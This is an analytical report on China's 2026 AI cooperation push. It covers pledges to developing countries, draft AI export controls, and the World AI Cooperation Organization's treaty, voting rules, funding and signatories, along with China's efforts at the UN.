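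The initiative is not binding. *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, from the digital-policy project CADE, describes it as an invitation to cooperate. *Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulations, lists it as "under deliberation". No foreign government appears as a supporter. Xinhua's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026) reports that the regulator proposed it together with unnamed "relevant parties".

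Neither China Daily nor Xinhua reports that Fu mentioned the agents initiative or the Chair's Statement to the delegates in New York. The closest reference in their accounts is the remark by Zambia's Moses Jeres about the commitments on AI standards made in Shanghai, but he did not say which document he meant.

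## What China offers developing countries

Xi ended his Shanghai speech with three pledges to developing countries for the next five years. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China will provide 5,000 "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs", develop AI application centres with six regional groupings, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. In its account, the ministry gives no budget or yearly targets and does not explain how China will choose the trainees or the 30 countries.

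### The three pledges

China's 5,000 training places over five years come to 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has roughly 130 members. If China spread the places evenly over 130 developing countries, each would get about eight a year, or 38 over the whole period.

The ministry does not define a training "opportunity", which could be a short seminar or a degree course. If every place were on a two-week seminar, the programme would provide about 40 person-years of teaching a year for the whole developing world. That is too little to train a national workforce of AI engineers. The programme could still be useful if China chose university lecturers, who would pass on what they learn, or officials who decide which AI systems a government buys.

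Some of the training may not be new. A Fudan University researcher wrote in an essay carried by the World Internet Conference (2026) that China had already launched courses this year for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries. The foreign ministry does not say whether places on such courses count towards the 5,000.

The application centres are for the African Union, the Arab League, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and CELAC, the bloc of Latin American and Caribbean countries. Some countries could use several centres, such as Egypt, which belongs to the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. But a single centre for the African Union would have to serve 55 members.

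The word "application" suggests that the centres will help people use existing AI on farms and in hospitals and factories, rather than develop new models. China has done similar work before. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a translation of a front-page article in People's Daily, mentions a China-ASEAN centre for AI in industry. It also describes a Chinese-built system for rice and prawn farmers in Cambodia's Takeo province. Sensors monitor the water, drones feed the prawns and farmers control the pond pumps remotely. Annual income per hectare reportedly rose from about $1,000 to more than $3,000. The article does not give the number of farms or compare them with similar farms without the system, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI.

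MAZU is the most specific of the three pledges. A weather-warning system has to collect observations, make a forecast, decide when it is dangerous and warn people in time to act, for example by stopping a port's cranes before the wind arrives. Global Times reports that MAZU has helped set up a system that does all of this at the Doraleh port in Djibouti, where sudden winds and heavy downpours often disrupt work.

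AI suits this task because a trained weather model can produce a forecast in minutes on very few chips, while conventional forecasting needs a supercomputer. According to Fudan University, the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said in Shanghai that MAZU was an example of a project that could bring results soon. But forecasts still need local measurements, and warnings need working phone networks. "Enabling" a country to use MAZU could mean anything from giving its weather office a login to installing and maintaining the whole system, from local measurements to warnings.

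### The planning agency's action plan

On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and other departments issued the AI Development Cooperation Action Plan. It is separate from the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives:

- supplying high-quality data
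- "inclusive access" to computing power
- sharing open-source software and models
- using AI in more sectors
- training skilled people
- developing rules and standards
- cooperating on AI safety
- promoting AI for the common good.

The plan is also industrial policy. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) reports that it provides for "international industrial cooperation platforms" as well as help for developing countries. For example, a platform that matches a foreign hospital with a Chinese supplier would both aid development and support Chinese industry.

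Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) notes that the plan does not mention WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The plan and WAICO have much in common, since Fu also named capacity-building, technical cooperation and applications among WAICO's areas of work. Still, the plan is a Chinese government document, and signing the treaty does not mean that WAICO's other members have agreed to it.

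Neither Xinhua nor Lexis China reports how much computing power China would provide, at what price or when. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) refers to "more inclusive intelligent computing services", and "services" may mean users would rent time on distant machines. Renting is quick and doesn't require a power plant, but it leaves users dependent on the supplier, and their data may leave the country. A local data centre gives a country more control but needs reliable electricity, cooling, technicians and advanced chips, and China itself is short of those chips.

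Fudan University reports that the NDRC proposed mechanisms for aligning countries' technical standards and making them work together. Like the proposed standards for AI agents, these could make it easier to combine products from several suppliers but favour companies whose technology already fits. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares this with the contests over railway connections and electric current, which he thinks rewarded the pioneers of the winning standard. The effect of China's proposal will depend on who writes the standards and whether other countries can change them.

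### How the offer compares with what countries need

At the briefing in New York, Zambia put computing power first, and Pakistan asked for data, models and tools as well. Leaders in Shanghai had made similar requests. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for fair access to AI technologies, data infrastructure and "localized tools", according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said no country should remain merely a consumer of AI.

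**Computing power.** Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to an African Data Centres Association survey cited by Global Times. The continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its capacity per person is less than 6 per cent of the world average. The capacity figure covers all data centres, including those that only store files or run websites, so it is a rough guide to computing power for AI. A 2025 World Bank report, also cited by Global Times, found that low- and middle-income countries lag far behind rich ones in available computing capacity.

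The three pledges do not include reducing this gap. The action plan addresses it but gives no quantity, so it is unclear whether China means a few free hours for researchers or enough to run a health service. Gill suggested a cheaper measure, which is to collect what developing countries have learned from building data centres, including budgets, technologies and suppliers, so that others can copy it. This would help a government that has money but lacks experience, though it would not pay for the chips.

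**Models that countries can adapt.** Adaptable models are the strongest part of China's offer, and their availability does not depend on the pledges. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. A Kenyan university could use them to train a model further on questions and answers in Swahili. The companies usually don't publish their training data and methods, so users can adapt the models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

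A free model can still be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A widely used AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of those chips just to hold the model, or 18 if engineers compressed the weights to half a byte each. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed in the same way, needs 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, though it is much less capable.

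Chinese open models have had more than 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Contributes to Global AI Governance* (2026). The total shows that the models are popular, but it is weak evidence of their popularity in developing countries, because the newspaper does not break it down by country and one developer's software may download the same model many times.

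**Data and skills.** China can share scientific and general-purpose datasets, but what countries most lack is often local data, such as speech in minority languages, crop records or scans from their own hospitals. Chinese experts could help collect and organize this data, but the published summaries do not specify who would own it or where it would be stored. The 5,000 training places would help, but they are few for so many countries, and engineers who return to a country without computing power may soon leave again.

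### Dependence or choice

The main criticism of China's offer is that free models and training will tie countries to Chinese technology. In the DigiChina collection, Schaefer of Trivium sees WAICO as a way of "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". The stack is everything an AI service is built from, including chips, data centres, models and applications.

Such dependence can build up through decisions that are each sensible. For example, an official attends a free course and learns to work with Chinese models. The official's ministry then builds a service on the model its staff know and rents the cloud computing that the model runs best on. Changing supplier a few years later means retraining staff, rewriting software and moving data.

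Zweifel-Keegan adds that users who test a Chinese model and build tools for it are doing free research for its developer. He also thinks China publishes weights partly because it lacks the computing power to serve the world from its own data centres. Publishing the weights shifts the computing costs to the countries that use the models.

Schaefer considers this offer "more attractive than most" because many countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules made by institutions they did not help create. For a government in that position, the realistic alternative to a Chinese model may be an inferior one or none at all.

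Relying on American suppliers also carries risks. Zweifel-Keegan points to a US government order, since reversed, that forced the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. A model that has already been downloaded cannot be cut off in this way. The United States has a programme to promote exports of American AI, and 78 companies have applied to join it. However, Zweifel-Keegan cites a Politico report that many of the largest AI companies doubt it will increase their foreign sales much.

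Both arguments can be right about different parts of the offer. A university that runs a downloaded model on its own computers depends very little on China and can switch to another open model if a better one appears. A government depends on China much more if a Chinese company runs its data centre or Chinese technicians keep its weather warnings working. The countries with the fewest computers and engineers gain most from the offer, but they are also the least able to use the technology independently.

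### The draft export controls

In October 2026, China proposed restricting some of the technology it had promised to share. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of 40 technologies that companies would be banned from exporting or would need a licence to export. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from 16 October until the final list takes effect.

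Some of the AI entries concern obvious dangers, such as technology for using AI to write and alter malicious software, which China would ban from export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on China's most sensitive data. Other entries would protect valuable know-how, such as how to design AI chips, by requiring companies to get a licence to export it.

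The draft's thresholds for large models include 10²⁶ calculations, 2 trillion parameters (another name for weights) and performance among the world's top ten, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The article does not specify whether a model must meet one of the thresholds or all of them.

How a foreign user gets access to a model matters as much as how powerful the model is. The table is based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

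| How a foreign user gets the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads a model that is already public | No export control |
| Downloads restricted technology that a company newly releases as open source | The company needs a licence, but gets it automatically |
| Uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No export control |
| Runs a small version of a restricted model on a local device | No export control |
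| Uses a restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, but the company can get an automatic licence |
| Has a restricted model installed on servers in the user's country | An export; the company needs a licence |
| Seeks technology on the prohibited list | No export allowed |

The exemptions preserve most of the openness that developing countries now benefit from. For instance, Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, but its weights are already public. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft is also milder than the limits on foreign access to the most advanced models that officials had discussed with large technology companies by July.

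Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that two leading Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered under the interim rules and completed their open-source releases and foreign licensing. In their first week, then, the rules did not stop open releases, but this is little evidence of how officials will treat more powerful models later.

The draft nevertheless puts more conditions on openness. Companies would still have to apply for an automatic licence, so the government would learn about each new release of restricted technology and could later make the licence harder to get. The controls are also strictest for the kind of access that gives users the most independence. A supplier would need no licence to let a bank in Nairobi use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but it would need one to provide a closed version that the bank could run on its own servers to keep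 customers' data in Kenya.

China also plans to favor WAICO members. The commerce ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that members need for capacity-building, sharing technology and writing rules together, but did not specify what that would involve. Easier exports for members of a Chinese-led organization would give governments a practical reason to join. This preference would also sort countries by membership, although Yuyuan Tantian describes China's limits as objective and technical, and contrasts them with an American approach that sorts countries by how far Washington trusts them.

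The draft appears to serve both security and commercial aims, which bears on Arcesati's question about China's motives. The ministry's explanation repeats Xi's phrase about "inherent and secondary risks" and warns of AI technology getting out of control, so Xi's concern had reached a regulation-making ministry by October. But the example it gives is malicious software used by attackers, which is misuse by people. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, defended the list in a Global Times interview as a way to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's advanced technology.

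### What China has delivered since July

On 26 October, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun discussed a progress report that China had just released at a forum in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) identifies it as a report on China's 2024 AI Capacity-Building Action Plan. The report covers two years of work, nearly all done before the Shanghai pledges. According to the Chinese text of Guo's answer, it treats access to technology as the starting point and the ability to develop AI independently as the goal. This is close to what Pakistan asked for in New York.

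Guo gave no figures for the three pledges. He gave none on 9 November either, when Xinhua quoted him as saying China would keep working to get WAICO running and would focus on practical help for the Global South. If China were filling the 5,000 training places at an even pace, it would have filled about 375 by early December.

Global Times names only one MAZU user, Djibouti, in its August article. The article does not give the installation date, so Djibouti may have been using the system before Xi promised it to 30 countries.

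## How the World AI Cooperation Organization works

WAICO needs other governments to ratify its founding agreement, help pay for it and take part in its decisions. That makes it harder to start than China's own training courses and weather systems, which China can run whenever it chooses. By November 2026 China counted 38 founding members, but it was the only one known to have ratified the agreement.

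Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has written a commentary on the agreement's main articles. He describes an organization with broad aims, only two permanent organs and a very low threshold for starting work. The signatories left many practical details for members to settle later.

### What WAICO may do

Article 2 contains four purposes: developing human-centred AI that is available to all, expanding international cooperation under fair and non-discriminatory conditions, narrowing the gap in access to AI, and dealing with its risks together. Article 3 turns these into more specific functions:

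- a platform that matches supply and demand among members
- cooperation on capacity-building
- aligning and coordinating members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- joint work on science and technology, including open-source software
- promoting global AI governance and its convergence with the UN's work
- cooperation with other international organizations.

The matching platform is the most commercial of these. Togo's health ministry, for example, might post a request for software that understands spoken Ewe, and a company in another member state might offer to build it. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article from SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists the platform as one of WAICO's three priorities, along with capacity-building and support for the UN.

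The third function on the list comes closest to rule-making. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi had left unclear whether the organization would have that power. "Align" and "coordinate" suggest cooperation rather than binding rules, but they go further than the "policy dialogue" Fu described in New York, because governments can hold a dialogue without bringing their rules closer together.

WAICO's guidelines will probably be recommendations unless its members agree to give it the power to bind them. Magliveras thinks it could even produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But an international organization has only the powers that its members give it, expressly or by implication, and none of the functions he lists would let WAICO impose a rule on a member that objected.

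Recommendations can still have large effects. If WAICO recommended a technical standard and most suppliers on its platform followed it, a hospital in Laos that bought through the platform would end up using the standard whether or not Laos had voted for it. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. A government without specialists can vote against a draft standard but will struggle to write a better one. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to "genuine pluralism" or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

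Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so governments will have to discuss AI in weapons elsewhere, as Fu did at the UN Security Council in September. The limit is harder to apply to technology, since software that counts cattle in drone footage can, with some retraining, count an army's trucks. This problem could come up early, because founding members Russia, Myanmar and Sudan have all fought wars in recent years. Magliveras mentions no test for telling civilian projects from military ones.

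### The Council and the Secretariat

Under Articles 5 and 6, WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Every member has a seat on the Council, which elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". That wording favours some rotation between regions but does not require it or exclude a Chinese chair.

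The Council can also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations. A government could apply to observe if it wanted to follow WAICO's work without paying for it or voting.

Because the Council may meet in full only once a year, much will depend on the Secretariat in Shanghai. In most international organizations, the permanent staff draft the budget, prepare the papers delegates discuss and choose which projects to put forward first. Diplomats from small countries often rely on those papers because they have nobody at home to write alternatives. The nationality of WAICO's staff, and who appoints their head, could therefore matter as much as the voting rules. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes how WAICO will choose that head.

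### How members vote

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of all members are present. It first tries to reach consensus, meaning that nobody formally objects. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. All members, including China, have equal votes.

If all 38 founding members have ratified, at least 26 (two-thirds, rounded up) must attend. If only 26 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 18 votes, again two-thirds rounded up. Fewer than half the members could then decide for the whole organization.

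| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These rules give China no veto in a large organization. Thirteen members could block a proposal if all 38 voted, and nine could if only 26 voted. China would need allies to block a proposal, though it would probably find them among governments that depend on its help. Thirteen members could also prevent any decision by staying away, since only 25 would be left. That could happen by accident if poorer members cannot afford to send someone to Shanghai every year.

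If the 29 original signatories were the only members, the quorum would be 20, and a decision could pass with as few as 14 votes, the smallest number that reaches two-thirds. Magliveras writes that any 13 votes would be enough, but 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent.

WAICO can begin with three members, and he also calculates that two of them would make a quorum and one vote in favour would then be enough. But one vote out of two is only half, so both members would have to agree unless one abstained and the Council followed the UN General Assembly's practice of not counting abstentions as votes.

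Even so, two governments could make decisions for the World AI Cooperation Organization. Magliveras objects that this would turn it into a bilateral arrangement and defeat the purpose of setting it up.

The Council's first decisions would also be unusually important, because it has to adopt financial regulations, decide how much each member pays and presumably write its own rules of procedure. If China and two close partners made those choices, countries that joined later would need a two-thirds majority to change them. But China has a reason to wait, because a tiny first meeting would undermine its argument that WAICO responds to the wishes of the Global South.

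### Who pays

Each member pays an annual contribution under Article 9. The Council bases the amounts on members' contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It can also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries.

Each class stands for a number of units. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Council approved a budget of $12 million and the members' classes added up to 240 units, so that each unit was worth $50,000. A country in a 40-unit class would pay $2 million and a country in a one-unit class would pay $50,000, but both would have the same vote.

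Magliveras finds it unclear why the signatories chose a postal model for an AI organization. One likely reason is convenience, since almost every country already has a UPU class and members can avoid a long argument over a new scale. The method is also easy to copy, because an annex to the UPU's 2025 budget explains how the value of a unit is determined, alongside the members' contributions (UPU 2024).

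The Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU) also based its members' contributions on their UPU classes until 2018. According to APPU's *Development of Financial Contributions System* (2025), its members later asked for a "sustainable, fair and equitable" system that reflected their level of development. WAICO's members may well have the same argument, since a country's postal union class is a poor guide to how much it will gain from AI projects.

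Article 9 also allows WAICO to accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and other bodies if the Council approves them and they do not distort WAICO's purposes. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. If the term includes members, China could pay for most of the organization's work through voluntary contributions, whatever its UPU class.

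Corporate gifts carry a more obvious risk. A cloud company might donate computing time worth millions of dollars to the organization, which also helps governments find suppliers and coordinates technical standards. The gift could help researchers who have no other access to computing power, but it could also make members dependent on that company. Council approval protects against this only if members are willing to refuse a gift that many of them need.

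The last source of income is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that WAICO may sell services to members, other states or international organizations. It could, for instance, charge a city for help setting up an AI system to manage traffic. The fees would make WAICO less dependent on its members but would also give its staff a reason to favour projects that pay.

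### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, such as a minimum standard of AI regulation or respect for human rights. A state that has not signed the treaty can join by acceding to it. The Council must approve each application, so membership is not automatic. If consensus failed, a third of the votes plus one would be enough to reject an application.

Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions. Magliveras thinks some members may consider leaving if few others join. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the general law of treaties would keep it in force even if departures left fewer than three members, though a body with two members would have little practical use.

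### Who has signed

The 29 original signatories sent representatives of very different rank to Shanghai on 16 July. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian president's office, among others. Some of these governments announced their founding membership at once. For example, *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, from Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice, treats the signature as enough for founding membership.

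Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July, the day of Fu's briefing. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the others used diplomats already posted to China. Because Fudan University reports that the eight signed, they too still have to ratify, although SESEC writes that they "acceded".

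The seven had almost certainly signed before Fu spoke, because Beijing is 12 hours ahead of New York in summer. So 37 is a better figure than 29 to compare with the more than 70 countries and organizations at his briefing. Zambia and Pakistan, the only delegations China Daily quoted, had both signed on 16 July.

The table follows SESEC's list and its grouping by region, which puts Russia in Asia.

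| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
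| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 3 November the number of founding member states had risen to 38. IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a state television report, attributes the figure to China's planning agency. The foreign ministry repeated it six days later. Neither named the 38th state, and no public announcement appears to identify it.

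China has not announced a deadline for becoming a founding member either. The 38th state was not on SESEC's list of 7 August, so it probably signed after the rush of signatures on 31 July and still counted as a founder. This suggests that there was no deadline at the end of July, and "founding member" may mean only that a state signed before WAICO started work.

Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the UN's membership. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure seems high, since those 37 states have roughly 3.3 billion people, about 40 per cent of the world total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

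No member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies is among the 37 named states. South Korea, Australia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Mexico are also missing. Thailand is missing too, although its prime minister attended the conference in Shanghai.

India's absence is especially awkward for China, because India also presents itself as a voice of the Global South. Its absence weakens the suggestion, which Magliveras reports, that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. Seven BRICS countries have signed (Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa), but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list of signatories.

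Magliveras expects the EU never to join WAICO because it already has its own binding AI law. Distrust of an organization that China proposed and will host is probably a bigger obstacle. The law alone is a weak reason to stay out, since China also regulates AI at home and nothing in WAICO's functions would require members to give up their laws.

The countries that design the most advanced chips and make the machines for producing them have not joined, which limits what members can do for one another, such as supplying the computing power Zambia asked for. Malaysia has large data centres and chip-packaging factories, and Russia and Brazil have capable engineers, but the other members will have to rely mainly on China for advanced models and large amounts of computing power.

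### Ratification and present status

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its yearly sessions, approved the agreement on 6 November. The decision, published by Xinhua, is one sentence long and contains no reservations, which are statements that a state will not accept part of a treaty. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua.

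Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. No other government appears to have announced one by early December. Unless two others have ratified without announcing it, the agreement is not in force and WAICO does not yet legally exist. Under general treaty law, those of the 38 founding members that have signed but not ratified need only avoid acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose.

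Chinese officials describe the organization as still being set up. Guo said China's ratification showed its commitment to WAICO's *choujian*, which means preparing to set something up. The planning agency spoke of moving towards "substantive operation".

SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership. China has not since announced a head, staff numbers or a budget. Officials may be recruiting people and preparing offices in Shanghai, but only the Council can approve contributions, and the Council cannot exist until the agreement is in force.

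Progress has been slower than with the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, whose convention was in force three months after signing. China's ratification of the WAICO agreement alone took 16 weeks. The delay may mean little, since many governments must wait for their parliament's consent. If there have not been two more ratifications by summer 2027, a year after the signing, it will be harder to explain the delay by procedure alone.

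The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body for the digital economy, uses the word "member" more strictly. It approved several candidates from Central Asia, the Caucasus and the Western Balkans in 2026, but each will become a member only after completing its national procedures and depositing an instrument of accession, the document that formally commits it (DCO, 2026). By that standard, WAICO's 38 signatories are not yet members.

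China's commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports for WAICO members, but did not specify whether this includes states that have signed without ratifying. If signing is enough, governments have little reason to ratify quickly. If they must ratify first, the promise could help China get the two ratifications it needs.

### Is WAICO the first intergovernmental AI organization?

Supporters sometimes describe WAICO as the first intergovernmental organization for AI, though the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 14 countries and the European Union launched in 2020, could also be called the first. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI aimed at developing countries, and links GPAI to the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies.

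Governments run GPAI, and it deals only with AI. Its members meet, set priorities and support expert work on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of jobs. GPAI was therefore an intergovernmental AI organization, in the everyday sense of "intergovernmental", six years before WAICO. Its membership was never purely Western. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia joined it and have also signed the WAICO agreement.

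GPAI has no treaty of its own. Its founders set it up through terms of reference, a political document that parliaments do not ratify, and it relies on the OECD for its secretariat. WAICO would have a treaty, its own Council and compulsory contributions. The Digital Cooperation Organization also has a founding treaty but covers the digital economy as a whole.

WAICO could therefore reasonably claim to be the first treaty-based organization devoted entirely to AI once its treaty takes effect. Of the two organizations, only GPAI has done any work so far. The treaty would make WAICO more durable, because a member would have to give a year's notice and settle its debts before leaving, but it also means WAICO has to wait for ratifications, which GPAI never needed.

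## How China brings the agenda into UN bodies

The July briefing was part of a longer Chinese effort at the UN. China also works through the General Assembly, the Security Council, the UN's two new AI bodies and an informal group of governments. It can make its case in all of them, but governments can adopt its wording as a UN decision only in the Assembly and the Security Council.

### The General Assembly and the 2024 resolution

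Any UN member can submit a draft resolution to the General Assembly. The sponsor circulates the draft and invites other delegations to informal consultations, where they ask for changes. Governments that like the result can co-sponsor it. If nobody asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts the draft by consensus. This shows that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, though some of the 193 members may still disagree with parts of the text.

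China took the draft of resolution 78/311 through four rounds of consultations, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process.

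In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States led it, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China. Fu called the American and Chinese resolutions complementary, saying the American one was "more general" and the Chinese one was about capacity-building.

Sources differ on whether the United States also co-sponsored the Chinese text. *Two positive signals from China-proposed resolution on international AI cooperation* (Vox South, 2024), an opinion piece first published in China Daily, counts the United States among the sponsors. ABC News reports only that the United States supported the resolution.

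To get consensus, China had to accept a lot of language from other governments. In the text, the UN General Assembly stressed that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase from the title of the American resolution. It also called for respect for human rights, recognized intellectual property and gave a role to companies and civil society.

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes the resolution as linking AI to national sovereignty, but the resolution does not use the word "sovereignty". The closest wording is a request that donors consider developing countries' "needs, policies and priorities", which is common in UN texts on aid.

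China did get a paragraph it could use against American restrictions, in which the Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of the vote, Fu criticized a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, saying such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. But the paragraph mentions neither investment nor export controls, and covers only AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy". American officials could therefore support the resolution and still go ahead with the restrictions.

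The resolution's practical results are modest. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face in AI, and asked UN agencies to help them "within their respective mandates and resources". An agency that wanted to train officials in Malawi, for example, would have to use its existing budget or find a donor.

The resolution lets Chinese diplomats describe a seminar or training course they organize as carrying out something the whole Assembly agreed to.

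AI has since become a common topic in General Assembly speeches. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 general debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. This gives China a much larger audience for its agenda, but governments do not adopt anything in the general debate.

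### The Group of Friends and the meeting of 5 May 2026

At the UN, a "group of friends" is a set of governments that meet informally about a subject. Governments can form one without permission from a UN body. The chairs can choose the topic, invite speakers and try out ideas without negotiating a text, but the group cannot adopt anything on behalf of the UN.

China founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building with Zambia, and the two countries co-chair it. Basu writes that the group has eighty "countries and UN entities" as members and that it submitted the 2024 resolution. But Fu (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that China submitted the resolution with a "core group" of states and started the Group of Friends with Zambia only afterwards.

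The group's work so far consists mainly of meetings and short courses. Fu said that by May 2025 China had held two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai, with more than 180 participants from over 40 countries. That April, China and Zambia had also sent a questionnaire to the wider UN membership and international organizations to ask what they wanted from the group. Fu called the response encouraging but did not say what governments had asked for.

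A year later, Fu counted four open meetings and three workshops in China, with "nearly 200 representatives from member states". That figure probably covers only the workshops, because a single meeting in New York drew more than 120 people. If so, the workshops averaged about 65 participants. A workshop of that size every few months would reach only one or two officials per developing country each year.

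The New York meeting took place at UN headquarters on 5 May 2026. It was a side event of the UN's yearly forum on science and technology for development, which began the next day, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026). Side events let organizers reach officials from many countries who are already in town. The audience came from more than 50 countries and international organizations, compared with more than 70 at the July briefing.

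China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, who spoke about open-source AI and an inclusive "global innovation ecosystem", according to Fudan University. Chinese and foreign experts presented work on engineering and on computing in deep space, topics not closely related to the needs of a health ministry that has no servers. Amandeep Gill asked for international cooperation to be based on policy, science and capacity-building.

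Fu announced that the group and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs would hold a workshop for African and Asia-Pacific countries in the Chinese province of Zhejiang at the end of May. Such a partnership is probably the most useful thing the group offers China. The department knows which ministries to invite, and officials who might hesitate to attend a purely Chinese course can tell their superiors that the UN is a co-host.

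American critics see these events as more than training. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the 5 May meeting as part of a campaign to shape UN frameworks for AI. Wong and Fedasiuk fear that other countries will copy Chinese rules, such as a requirement that developers check samples of their training data for "illegal and negative" information. American companies, they argue, would then have to censor their models, build a separate version for each market or stay out of those countries.

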